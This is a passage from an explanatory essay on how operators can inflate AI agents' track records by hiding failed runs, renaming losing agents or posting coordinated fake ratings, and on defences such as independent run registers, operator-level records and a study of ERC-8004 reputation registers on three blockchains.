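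Longer records are harder to fake this way, because doubling the number of agents extends the best streak you'd expect by only one correct answer. A million random guessers would have about a 0.1% chance of producing even one streak of 30 correct answers. A sealed record of that length would be persuasive even if nobody knew how many agents the operator had started.

### Opening every run in advance

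For shorter records, customers need a register of runs. Before each run, the operator would open an entry with an independent registrar, who would number it and set a deadline for the result. Any entry without a result by the deadline would count as a failure. Investment firms follow the same principle for portfolios when they keep closed ones in their past results.

With 64 guessing agents, the register would contain 384 forecasts. If the operator reported only the perfect agent's forecasts, the operator would get credit for 6 of the 384, or 1.6%. If it reported them all, about half would be right. In the 200-task example, reporting only the stretch with 36 successes would give 18%, while reporting everything would give 60%. An unreported run already gets the worst possible score, so reporting it can't lower the operator's score.

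A trading account has no exact equivalent of a failed task. The register could treat an unreported account as having lost all its money, but it would be fairer and more accurate for the registrar to get the return from the broker. The rules should also let the operator cancel an entry if an accident, such as a server breakdown, happens before the agent receives its task. They shouldn't allow cancelling after that, because operators could easily use it to drop hard tasks.

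The register's weakness is that it misses runs nobody enters. With forecasts, unregistered runs don't help the operator much. The operator could privately test 64 agents that guess and register the winner, but only later forecasts would count, and the winner would have a 50% chance of getting the next one right. With backtests, public benchmarks and ordinary tasks, the operator could do the run first and register it afterwards, which is also a weakness of preregistration.

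Someone therefore has to compare the register with an independent record, as Zhao and colleagues recommend for agents' logs. That record could again be the customer's ticket system for a coding agent, or the broker's list of the operator's accounts for a trading agent. An account that isn't in the register points to a hidden run. A register entry with no matching account also needs an explanation. The operator could still hide runs by opening accounts with a second broker that the registrar doesn't know about.

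Secure hardware might make runs harder to hide. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest using it to run the software that relays an agent's tool calls. Outsiders could then check that this software records the calls and hasn't been modified. They leave this idea for future work, and it wouldn't stop an operator from running another copy of the agent elsewhere.

### A new name for a losing agent

A register that lists results by agent is easy to defeat, because an operator can retire a losing agent and restart it under a new name. An operator that runs one random guesser at a time, and replaces it after its first wrong answer, needs on average 64 names and 126 forecasts to get one with six right answers in a row. At one forecast a day, that takes about four months.

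*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) explains why agents are hard to identify. Anyone with a model's weights can run many copies, agents often keep no memory between sessions, and operators can change an agent's prompts, tools and access keys. A hash of the weights identifies only the model, which thousands of unrelated agents may share, while a hash of the agent's whole configuration would change if someone corrected a typo in the prompt. Many organizations don't try to tell their agents apart. In one analysis the paper cites, 45.6% ran agents on shared access keys.

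It makes more sense to attach the record to the operator, a person or firm that a registrar can identify. All 64 guessing agents would then count toward the same record, whatever their names. The registrar would also have to check who owns the operator, because an owner could also get a clean record by setting up a new company.

### Ratings from strangers

Public reputation registers instead let other people or agents rate an agent. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for such registers, has been running on the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026. It defines one register for agents' identities, one for ratings and one for independent checks of their work. For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected the identity and rating records from three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They found no working register of independent checks on any of those blockchains.

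| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as possibly coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings after removing flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

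The rules forbid an agent's registered owner or operator from rating it, but either can rate it from another account. Reviewers don't have to show that they used the agent. On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of the ratings had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. The standard suggests labels for success rates and trading yields, so anyone with a second account can post a flattering, unchecked track record.

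A single rating can also have an enormous effect, because the built-in summary is a plain average and ratings can be almost any size. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about –155,000 would reduce that to zero. Capping ratings at 100 would help only a little. To raise an average of *m* over *n* ratings to a target *t*, someone would have to post

*n*(*t* − *m*)/(100 − *t*)

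ratings of 100, rounded up. For the median agent, one was enough to reach 90.

To look for duplicate identities, Xiong and colleagues traced the account that first sent money to each reviewer and flagged reviewers with a common source. This method may flag too many reviewers, because unrelated people can get their first funds from the same place, such as an exchange. But the largest groups also gave the same scores and labels to one agent after another, which looks automated. Among agents that also had other ratings, the flagged reviewers' ratings typically raised the score by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

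Identities in ERC-8004 are transferable, so an operator that wants a good record can buy an agent that already has one. An operator with a bad record can also register a new agent.

Xiong and colleagues recommend tying each rating to a completed payment or a verified task, replacing the average with a median or similar measure, and limiting the combined influence of reviewers who share a source of funds. *AgentValve* (2026) proposes a limit based on how much trust honest agents extend to a group, so the group can't raise the limit by adding identities. These measures would make false reviews more expensive, although an operator could still hire its own agent and lose little more than the fees. Even if every review were honest, the ratings would cover only the jobs someone chose to rate, so a customer still couldn't tell how many runs the operator had started.
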